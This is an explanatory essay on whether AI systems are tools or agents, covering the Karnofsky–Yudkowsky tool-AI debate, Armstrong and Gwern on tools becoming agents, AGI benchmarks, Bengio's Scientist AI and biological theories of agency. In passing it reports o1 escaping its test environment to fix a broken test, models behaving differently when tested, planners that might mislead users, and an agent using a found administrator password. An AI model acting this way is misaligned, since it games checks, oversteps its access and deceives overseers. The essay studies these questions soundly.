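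They may disagree less about machines than about which decision counts. Suppose an army sends a drone across a border to find and destroy radar stations, and at four in the morning the drone picks one and dives. Yampolskiy would presumably say that a person used a tool, since a person decided to deploy it. By Aguirre's definition the drone is strongly autonomous, because it performed a complex action in the real world with nobody supervising. Of the six attack tasks, the army decided to attack and chose the target in general terms. The drone chose the particular station and the moment, carried out the steps, and dealt with whatever got in its way. Both men could accept this description. But the drone did much more of the attack than a gun does, and calling both of them tools hides the difference. (Yampolskiy was speaking in interviews, mostly about human extinction, so it would be unfair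 to read his remarks on drones as a worked-out theory.)

Aguirre also gives a better account of what narrowness does guarantee. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it will only ever play chess. A general system can be unpredictable in its scope and in the kinds of thing it does, as well as in its results. Yampolskiy makes a related point about testing. The makers of a program that schedules flights can list the likely mistakes, such as a departure after the date on which the traveller needs to arrive, and check for each one. Nobody could write such a list for a system capable of discovering new physics. Likewise, the drone's owners may not know which radar station it will hit, but they can be fairly sure that it won't take up an unrelated task.

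### An aim fixed in advance

Even if a person must always set a narrow system's aim, the system can attack without that person present. A computer worm or a homing torpedo, like Johnson's landmine, carries out an aim that somebody set earlier.

Aguirre writes that an AI system's goal can come from its training, as winning does for a Go program, or from a user, as when people give ChatGPT a task. The system may also create a goal that is only indirectly connected with its training. Aguirre calls the claim that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense", and says that popular models rarely show such goals because their developers train them out. The argument about narrow systems rules out only goals that the system creates for itself, and somebody who wants a narrow weapon doesn't need those, because training can supply the goal. Aguirre observes that a system created by a military would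 probably be bad for some people on purpose.

A weapon can also be narrow without being clumsy. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any well-defined task a person can do, developers could construct a score and train a narrow system to do the task better than people. He lists drone racing among the contests that AI already wins. Recognising a radar signal and steering towards it are also well-defined tasks.

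The idea that a narrow system models nothing outside its task is also less reassuring when the task is attacking. A chess program doesn't represent victims because the game doesn't involve any, but a targeting system's small model of the world covers targets, so it contains just what the system needs for an attack.

Narrowness does make a system worse at overcoming obstacles. Aguirre notes that even driving, which looks like a narrow task, takes extensive knowledge of the real world to do reliably enough to be safe. A weapon that meets something its designers didn't think of, such as a decoy or a school bus parked beside the radar, will probably fail or hit the wrong thing. This makes it a worse weapon, and perhaps a more dangerous one, but it still attacks without an operator.

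### Two meanings of "not general"

People who say that an AI system falls short of general intelligence can mean two different things. They may mean a single-purpose machine, such as a chess program or a missile that homes on radar, or a language model that can write software, translate Portuguese and explain a tax form but does too few things well enough for them to call it AGI. Fridman described the language models of 2024 as if they were single-purpose machines. Some people classify them that way because the models learn only one task, predicting words. Aguirre calls that misleading, because predicting text well takes many different abilities.

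Aguirre uses separate terms for the two ideas. "General-purpose AI" covers any system that can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, and he thought in 2025 that it had already arrived. "Full AGI" means a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He points out that no human meets that standard. Human criminals have therefore always committed crimes without meeting it.

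In late 2026, people disputed whether the best models qualified as AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", and within days Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither of them named a definition or a test. Bauschard (2026) settled on "proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a newsletter for teachers.

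Part of the trouble is that definitions of AGI measure different things, so a model can do well by one and badly by another. The Chinese essay *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why are we still unwilling to call it AGI?", 虎嗅网, 2026) compares four of them. OpenAI's is based on economic value, the AI researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on how far AI speeds up research.

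Astra's test results give something to both sides. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When will AGI really have arrived?"), collects several of them.

| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | Work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's own software | The same, but keeping its hidden reasoning from one request to the next | 99.9% |
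| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out work close to real office processes | 41.4% |

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the first test, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. 吴 concludes that Astra can approach or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still often fails when a job is long and its goal is vague. According to 虎嗅网, Astra can work alone for 12 hours with a 50% chance of success, but for only 70 minutes with an 80% chance.

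These are good reasons for an employer to hesitate, but they matter less to an attacker. A thief with many targets may be satisfied with breaking into half of them, even though an office couldn't use an assistant that failed that often. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a failure may alert the defenders. Many steps of a break-in can also be checked immediately, such as whether a password works. In that respect, hacking may be closer to the mathematics test, where Astra did very well, than to office work.

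A system can fall short of AGI and still be autonomous. 吴 notes that OpenAI's definition requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and Aguirre's full AGI has to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that misses any one requirement fails the definition, even if it is autonomous. Someone may refuse to call Astra AGI because of its score on office work, but Astra may still not need a person to approve each step.

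Evidence about single-purpose machines therefore can't settle the question for language models, or the other way round. A homing torpedo shows that a machine can select a target and strike it without an operator. But a person gave the torpedo its goal, so it isn't evidence that a language model could form the goal of attacking by itself. If a language model did break into a computer that nobody had told it to touch, that would not be a reason to suspect chess programs, which have no information about other computers. The harmlessness of chess programs also doesn't show that a language model trained on thousands of accounts of break-ins is harmless.

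## The view that tools are turned into agents

Yuval Noah Harari, whose television remarks prompted Margaryan's essay, thinks AI differs from every earlier technology because it can make decisions by itself. "An atom bomb could not decide who to bomb; AI can," he said in an interview with Edwards (2024), *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, whereas AI is a knife that can decide this for itself (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

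AI is probably not the first technology that can make decisions. If deciding means selecting an option according to what a machine senses, a homing torpedo decides which ship to hit. If it means weighing reasons as a person does, Harari hasn't shown that AI does it either. His examples suggest a better reading, which is that people can hand a capable AI system a great many kinds of decision. In an interview with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he lists AIs that decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place, and predicts that armies will use AIs to decide whom to kill. In each case an institution hands over the decision. A torpedo can take on only one kind of choice, and nobody could hand the choice of city to an atom bomb.

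On this view, whether a system is an agent depends partly on what people do with it, so the same system could change from a tool into an agent. Harari compares AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom King Vortigern invited to Britain to fight his enemies, and who then took the country. But the mercenaries were already agents when the king hired them, while many AI systems at first only answer questions. In 2012, people who worried about advanced AI argued over whether such systems would stay that way.

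### Displaying a plan and carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the argument with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique of a nonprofit that worked on making superhuman AI safe. He objected that the institute assumed any general AI would be an agent. A forum user reposted this objection separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

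Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get anyone to take the route.

Karnofsky then defines a tool and an agent as two-step programs that share their first step.

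| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, using the existing data | The same |
| Step 2 | Display the action, its likely consequences and other good options | Execute the action |

For a drive across town, the quantity might be time saved and the action might be taking the ring road. Google Maps shows the driver that route, while a self-driving car drives it.

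Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate a calculation from the action that follows it, they can write "display" instead of "execute". For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could either speak its answer or list its best candidates with their scores. He thought the same would probably hold for general AI, and that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In his view, such a system would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. Unlike an agent that people confine and force to answer questions, it would have no goals to pursue if it got out.

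He anticipated the objection that a planner may need to collect data, which is itself an action. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that a programmer who did that would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

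### The loop

In an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote his tool out as a short program. It goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and keeps the action with the best score. The last line tells the computer to report that action, and changing "report" to "execute" would turn the program into an agent.

A language-model agent does much the same thing repeatedly:

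1. Observe. The software gives the model its goal and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. Plan. The model writes the next action, such as a command to open a file.
3. Act. The software executes the command.
4. Observe again. The software adds the result to the record and goes back to step 2. It stops when the model reports that the job is done, or when it reaches a limit on time or money.

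Many people have carried out this loop by hand with a chatbot. Someone whose printer has stopped working describes the problem, and the chatbot suggests a command. They paste it into their computer, paste the error message back, and get another command. The person may not understand any of the commands, and then they do little except copy text and decide whether to stop. A few lines of code can do the copying, with no change to the model.

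The loop doesn't make the model better at the job. A weak model may try the same failed command forty times, so the loop is of little use until the model can notice its mistakes and try something else. But whoever writes the loop doesn't have to build the model, which is much harder.

A person who writes such a loop, connects it to a capable model and orders it to break into a particular company's network has decided to attack and chosen the target. The machine carries out the steps, deals with obstacles and keeps the operation running, and it may also choose when to attack. With a chatbot used by hand, the same person would have to be at the keyboard for every command.

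### Whether a displayed plan is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thought a tool sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. The program would need to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan to the user. Nobody knew how to build any of these parts at the level general AI would require.

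Even explaining a tool's advice is hard. If the chess computer Deep Blue advises moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky also imagines a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, where no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. A biologist could now check with AlphaFold, but that means trusting another machine. A person who approves such a plan has made the decision only in a limited sense, because they don't know what they are approving.

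Programmers could require the plan to be understandable, but then they have to specify how the program scores an explanation. If the score depends on how good the outcome is, the program may give the user a false prediction because acting on it leads to a good outcome. If the score depends on how happy the user is, the program may favour whatever pleases them. Yudkowsky concludes that an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English", and that safety depends on what the program calculates.

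Karnofsky has a reasonable answer. Google Maps scores *routes* by how quickly they get the driver home. If it scored its *messages* that way, it might exaggerate a traffic jam to keep the driver off a slow road. A planner that scores only plans has no such incentive to mislead. But this protects users only if developers build the system that way, and they often train chatbots by scoring messages on whether people approve of them.

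Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust the fuel mix and factory robots move without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that interacts with them and overlook the rest. He explained that people design software to wait for human advice when the advice is worth more than the delay, which it often isn't. Yudkowsky was clearly right, and his explanation is also a good guide to later events.

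### When the best plan uses the planner

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Oxford, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a good enough planner would often recommend being turned into an agent. When somebody asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have, the tool is one of those resources, and may be the most intelligent of them. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal."

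For example, suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI system how to keep a website running overnight. The shopkeeper could hire a technician for the night shift or give the system the password and let it restart the site whenever the site fails. The second plan is cheaper and faster, and a planner with nothing to gain could honestly rank it first. The shopkeeper agrees with the recommendation and hands over the password.

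The plan need not be so explicit. In an earlier post, *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong pointed out that most plans work better if the AI system oversees them, so its advice will tend to bring people back for more advice. He also thought that users would depend heavily on the summary of a plan, because an efficient plan for a large goal would be a long list of steps such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician and typing certain commands, and few people could work out from the list what the steps would lead to.

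One reader of the 2014 post objected that a tool with a limited task will do the task and stop, just as Google Maps doesn't send someone to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that even if a tool stops after making a suggestion, that suggestion can be to turn the tool into an agent. Another reader expected future tools to develop gradually from present ones, which had never turned themselves into agents.

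Armstrong makes two claims that need different assumptions. The first, that a planner might recommend its own use, only requires the planner to be competent and to count itself among the available resources. Google Maps doesn't count itself as a resource, but a language model trained on text about language-model agents can. The second claim is that a tool might hide this part of the plan from its user, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. This requires a system that favours some results of its advice over others, and Karnofsky's tool, by definition, has no such preferences.

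### What human approval costs

The pseudonymous writer Gwern gives a simpler reason in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*: people are slow. Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* gets, the result can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only make the system twice as fast.

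Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to move a company's records to a new server. If a person spends two minutes approving each step, the approvals take 6 hours 40 minutes. If the model and its software need five seconds per step, they take about 17 minutes in all. Approvals then account for 96% of the total time. Making the model and software infinitely fast would shorten the job by only 4%, while dropping the approvals would make it 25 times as fast.

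The approvals might have caught some serious mistakes, however. For example, at step 60 the agent might be unable to open a folder, find an administrator's password in an old file and propose to use it. At step 140 it might propose to delete a folder that looks like a duplicate but holds the only copy of last year's payroll. At step 190 it might draft an email to every customer, including those who asked the company never to write to them. Someone who actually spent two minutes on each proposal would have a fair chance of stopping all three. The agent could make all of these proposals without malice, even though using the password at step 60 is what an attacker would do.

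People don't stay that attentive for long. After dozens of harmless proposals, a person may give the payroll folder only a two-second glance. Even a careful person might miss a harmful line in a long script, or a series of steps that do damage only in combination. Gwern saw signs that the American military's drone operators were becoming rubber stamps, and describes a similar decline in "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves and the programs checked for blunders. Later the humans mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

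A compromise is to ask for approval only when a step is risky. If five of the 200 steps need two minutes each, the job takes about 27 minutes, which keeps most of the speed. But having a person look at all 200 steps to find those five would save little time. In practice the agent or another program has to find them, and either one might mistake the payroll folder for a duplicate.

An attacker has less reason than the company to have a person approve an agent's actions. If the company's agent deletes the wrong folder, the company loses its own payroll records, whereas most of the damage from an attacker's mistakes falls on somebody else. Some attackers will still want to supervise, because a clumsy step could alert the victim or expose the attacker, but they can limit this to the steps that put them at risk.

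### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose its own data and decide how much computation to spend on it. A potter who wants to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a glaze cracks would need roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures to get within about a degree. If the potter tests at 500 first, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, ten tests are enough. In general, to get the error below ε on a problem like this, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples if they arrive at random, but only log(1/ε) if it can choose them.

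A program also gets more from the same hardware if it can spend longer on the hard parts of a problem and skip the easy ones. Some skills are nearly impossible to learn from records of random behaviour. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a recording of it contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, sees what happens and adjusts can improve. Gwern's best example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and surpassed human players only after it had played against itself.

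Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it does as well as a tool when actions don't help and better when they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting.

These are good arguments about training, but they don't show that the finished system has to act in the world. Gwern uses "action" for anything a program selects, including which part of a photograph to examine more closely. A program can select in that sense and still do nothing until somebody uses it. AlphaGo, which trained by playing against itself, is an example. Gwern's argument about speed is stronger here, because it gives people a reason to let the finished system act.

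Training may also make a system more agent-like without anyone intending it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky's co-written 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The supplement also notes that AI companies are building agents on purpose, because their customers want them. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

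### Designs that are meant to stay tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed about where the market would lead. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the subject of Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". People would have many systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, instead of one general agent. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could eventually do anything a general agent could, without any of them pursuing a broad goal of its own. Gwern summarises Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will prevail in the market despite the benefits of agency.

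Drexler was partly right about how people would organise the work. In 2026 a team of Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, according to an account Putera quotes. Many agents shared the work, roughly as Drexler imagined, but they all used one general-purpose model rather than a set of specialised ones. People could also combine limited services to carry out an attack. One service could find vulnerable computers, another could write the code to enter them and a third could send it. None of the three would need the aim of attacking anyone, and once someone had connected them, they could run without that person's further involvement.

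Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to design AI systems so that they don't become agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it rather than act in it. LawZero, the nonprofit where he develops the idea, says that agency rests on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to affect the world), each of which is a matter of degree. The plan is to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

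Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a formal argument. At the center of the design is a predictor, which receives a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. Two rules are meant to keep goals out of it:

- The training data distinguishes facts from claims. If an author writes that a drug works, the data records that the author wrote this, not that the drug works. The predictor then has to explain why people say things instead of learning to talk as they do, which might include imitating their goals.
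- Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. It can predict the effects of a forecast, but it gets no reward for making a forecast that brings about some preferred result.

This is similar to the difference between scoring routes and scoring messages, but the rule covers the whole training process. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the added risk is too high.

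The central result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause a certain kind of serious harm even behind the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As a hypothetical example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

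The inequality is proved, but the claim that *C* and *R* are small depends on further argument. Bengio and colleagues reason that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random variation is very unlikely to produce and training does not directly encourage. This is plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a working system. The paper also lists requirements for the process of preparing the data but does not provide a finished method. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

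Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only the predictor. Somebody could write a program that lists a thousand possible commands, uses the predictor to find the one most likely to break into a particular computer, runs it and repeats. The whole system would be an agent that breaks into computers, even though the predictor would be honest and have no goals. The guardrail is meant to block such commands, but it can't if the person running the system removes it. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions.

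Other researchers have built agents directly. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system of the same name that carries out a research project by itself, from the first idea to the finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major AI conference.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, treats the dispute as open in her 2025 talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*. She calls the tool view a very reasonable starting point, because it fitted nearly all AI systems of the time and people have long experience with tools. If the tool view stays true, the main concern is what people do with AI rather than what goals the AI has. She has doubts because developers grow AI systems through training instead of assembling them from parts they understand, some models can tell when they are being tested and behave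 differently, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build autonomous, general systems.

Toner also suggests a middle position, in which AI resembles a market or a bureaucracy. Both keep working when one person stops using them, and it makes sense to ask what they are optimising for, even though they are not minds. A bureaucracy can evict a family through a series of routine decisions without any official intending it. Similarly, an automated attack could come from many systems that each do a small job, which would make it hard to say who or what had decided to attack.

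### Karnofsky's prediction in late 2026

Karnofsky predicted that a general AI could run as a tool and said we should expect this by default. One reader of the April 2023 forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* gave him credit for partly foreseeing chatbots such as ChatGPT. But the reader thought Gwern was winning the argument, because people were turning those models into agents as fast as they could.

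That still seems about right. The first widely used general-purpose models answered a question and then did nothing until the next one, which is much closer to Karnofsky's picture than to the agents the Singularity Institute had in mind. He was also right that developers can separate planning from acting. The same model can be used in a chat window or run in a loop. Feng and colleagues made a similar point when they called autonomy a design decision.

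But tools have not remained the default for demanding work. The browser agents and the habits of Claude Code users described earlier were early signs of a shift to agents, and the Fermat proof and the AI Scientist show how far people have since taken that shift in research. Agents have not replaced tools, because AI systems still respond to billions of ordinary questions with only an answer. The prediction was also strictly about AGI, and people disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

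Karnofsky was most wrong about what people would consider reasonable. He expected conventional wisdom to discourage programmers from letting a powerful system act before they were very sure of it. Instead, large companies advertise their systems' ability to act, and hackers have used such agents in real campaigns. He also expected a tool to show its reasoning, with a score for each option. Language models don't contain a list of scored actions that a user can read, and their explanations of their answers can be wrong.

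By 2016 Holden Karnofsky had changed his mind about the wider risk from advanced AI. He wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once assumed experts had good reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one. He had since concluded that no field had the relevant expertise. He now works at Anthropic, which sells agents, as he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

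The weak point in his 2012 argument was that the separation between planning and acting can be reversed. If a programmer can make an agent safe by replacing "execute" with "display", a customer, a competitor or a thief can change it back.

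## What separates a tool from a living agent

Replacing "display" with "execute" lets a program carry out its plans, but some philosophers and biologists deny that this makes it an agent. They hold that an agent must be alive, or at least organised much like a living thing, and that a language model in a loop is only a machine doing someone else's task. Computer scientists use the word more loosely. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have an inner life or much moral responsibility. Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents take it for granted that such systems can act.

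If only living things can carry out attacks, then every attack by an AI system is really a person's attack. But life might matter only because living things have something to lose. In that case, a machine with no stake in the outcome could still break into a bank.

### What an organism has

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares definitions from AI, robotics and biology and finds that they share the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal, in some environment. The paper turns this idea into three conditions, all of which an agent must meet.

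- Individuality. The system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell builds its own membrane.
- Interactional asymmetry. The system is the source of its activity, and doesn't merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
- Normativity. The system acts by norms of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but a fox can fail to catch a rabbit.

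Interactional asymmetry is the hardest of these to pin down. It can't simply mean that the system supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. It is also hard to measure from outside, since somebody diving off a cliff and somebody falling off it move through the air in nearly the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations, in which *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its environment and *p* stands for some of the conditions under which they interact:

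d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

The equations for *S* and *E* mean that agent and environment each affect how the other changes, which is as true of a pebble in a stream as of a diver. The equation for *p* means that the agent sometimes changes the conditions themselves. The diver did this by jumping, which replaced solid rock with free fall, but the person who fell did not.

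The paper applies the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that takes in a useful substance by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

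An organism's norms come from having to stay alive. A cell is a network of chemical reactions that would run down if they stopped supporting one another, so some things are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone thinks. Sugar, for example, keeps the reactions going, while poison disrupts them. A bacterium that swims toward sugar is doing what it must to survive.

Biologists call this kind of organisation autopoiesis, or self-production. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how it works in a single cell:

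1. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
2. The proteins fold into working shapes and the fats assemble into membranes. This happens only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition.
3. The membranes and proteins control what enters and leaves the cell, which keeps the fluid right and brings in nutrients for the metabolism.

Each step depends on the others, and nobody outside the cell assembles it. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make the candle it burns.

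### Why Jaeger calls AI mimicry

Jaeger argues that AI systems imitate agency without having any. Their goals always come from whoever wrote the program, chose the training data or set the task. Engineers also keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, whereas a cell's DNA encodes the enzymes that read it. An algorithm operates in what Jaeger calls a small world, where every problem is already well defined, while an organism has to work out what its problems are from scarce and often misleading information.

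Jaeger accepts that software can have a purpose and can even choose among tasks without direct human intervention, but argues that it always does so on somebody's behalf. In Jaeger's view, making a model larger wouldn't change this, because agency depends on how a system is organised.

One objection to the biological account is that a bacterium didn't choose its goal either. Natural selection shaped bacteria to seek sugar, much as training shapes a language model to predict words or finish tasks. A defender can answer that the important difference is how failure affects the system. A bacterium falls apart if it stops finding food, but a language model doesn't change when it writes bad code, and a copy of it can sit on a disk for years. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) say that ChatGPT lacks the precariousness of living things.

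The difference is real, but staying alive doesn't explain everything organisms do. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Jaeger notes that most such sacrifices benefit relatives, which explains why bees sting but also means the bee isn't the only one with something at stake.

### A bacterium, a missile and a language-model agent

The bacterium meets all three conditions, so it is an agent on this account, but a missile that homes in on radar is not. Factory workers assemble the missile, and it can't repair or replace any of its parts. Barandiaran and colleagues say that robots count as single things only because their parts hold together and people find the whole useful, and the same is true of a missile. Its norm, hitting the radar, belongs to the army that bought it. The missile also destroys itself by meeting this norm, whereas meeting its own norms helps a bacterium survive.

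The missile does better on interactional asymmetry, since it carries its own fuel and moves its fins to steer. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably still find it lacking, because they want the system as a whole to drive its activity, and a guidance unit that follows a fixed rule is only one part.

It is hard to say what the individual would be in a language-model agent. Barandiaran and Almendros consider the text passing through the model, the model itself, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. They also find no norms that belong to the system, because developers set the training objective from outside. As evidence, they note that a chatbot doesn't notice its own mistakes until somebody asks about them. This argument fits early chatbots better than current agents, which read an error message and try something else. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply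 that the error still matters only to the user.

Barandiaran and Almendros do accept that language-model agents partly meet the asymmetry condition. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes. But each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, and when developers add memory, planning and software tools, the model can partly reshape the situation it reacts to. They conclude that such systems are automatic but not autonomous, meaning that the systems can work without human supervision but can't set their own norms. That is a much stricter sense of "autonomous" than the one used in this report.

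Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 paper relies on biology, but they say that life is sufficient for agency, not necessary, because other networks of processes, such as habits, might sustain themselves in a similar way. Suppose a program earned money by writing software and paid for the server it needed to keep earning. Each of these processes would stop without the others. The program would come close to meeting their definition, though hardly anyone would call it alive.

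### Accounts that leave life out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained agency in terms of how people predict behavior. People take the physical stance when they predict what an object will do from the laws of physics and what they know about its construction. They take the intentional stance when they treat the object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. In Dennett's view, a system has goals if ascribing goals to it helps people predict or understand it.

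In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because it doesn't explain why the stone's path curves. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions and predict the same behaviour. For a computer that plays Go, the intentional stance, which describes a system by what it wants, is clearly more useful. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's network would be a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play quite well.

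The intentional stance is useful against intruders too. If an intruder has moved from a company's mail server to its payroll database, the security team will do better to ask what it is after than to study the numbers inside a model, and they can ask this without knowing whether it is a person or a machine. But that doesn't show that the intruder cares about the payroll. Jaeger could take the intentional stance toward a chess program during a game and still deny that it wants anything.

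Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set three criteria of a different kind. An agent is interactive, meaning it changes its state in response to a stimulus. It is autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without one. And it is adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer considers. For example, a spam filter that learns from complaints is adaptable to someone who sees only the inbox, where its rules seem to change from week to week, but not to a programmer who reads the code and finds one fixed learning rule.

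A missile with a fixed guidance rule is interactive but not adaptable. It is autonomous because its clock and motor run without further signals. A language-model agent is adaptable to an observer who watches its behaviour change as it reads its own notes, but not to one who looks only at the numbers in the model, which stay fixed while it works. Floridi and Sanders think that an artificial agent can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility.

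Floridi later described AI as "agency without intelligence". According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by him, people had always assumed that acting intelligently requires being intelligent, but AI systems now solve problems and cause serious consequences without understanding or intention. Floridi therefore disagrees with Jaeger about the word "agent", but both deny that there is a mind behind the behaviour.

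Barandiaran and Almendros find this too liberal, because not everything a system puts out is an action. They contrast reaching for a bicycle, which is an action, with being blown toward it by the wind. But this example doesn't show that action requires life. Someone reaching for a bicycle will also step around a puddle to get to it, which the wind wouldn't make them do. A language-model agent that tries another way into a folder when the first is blocked is, in this respect, more like the person reaching.

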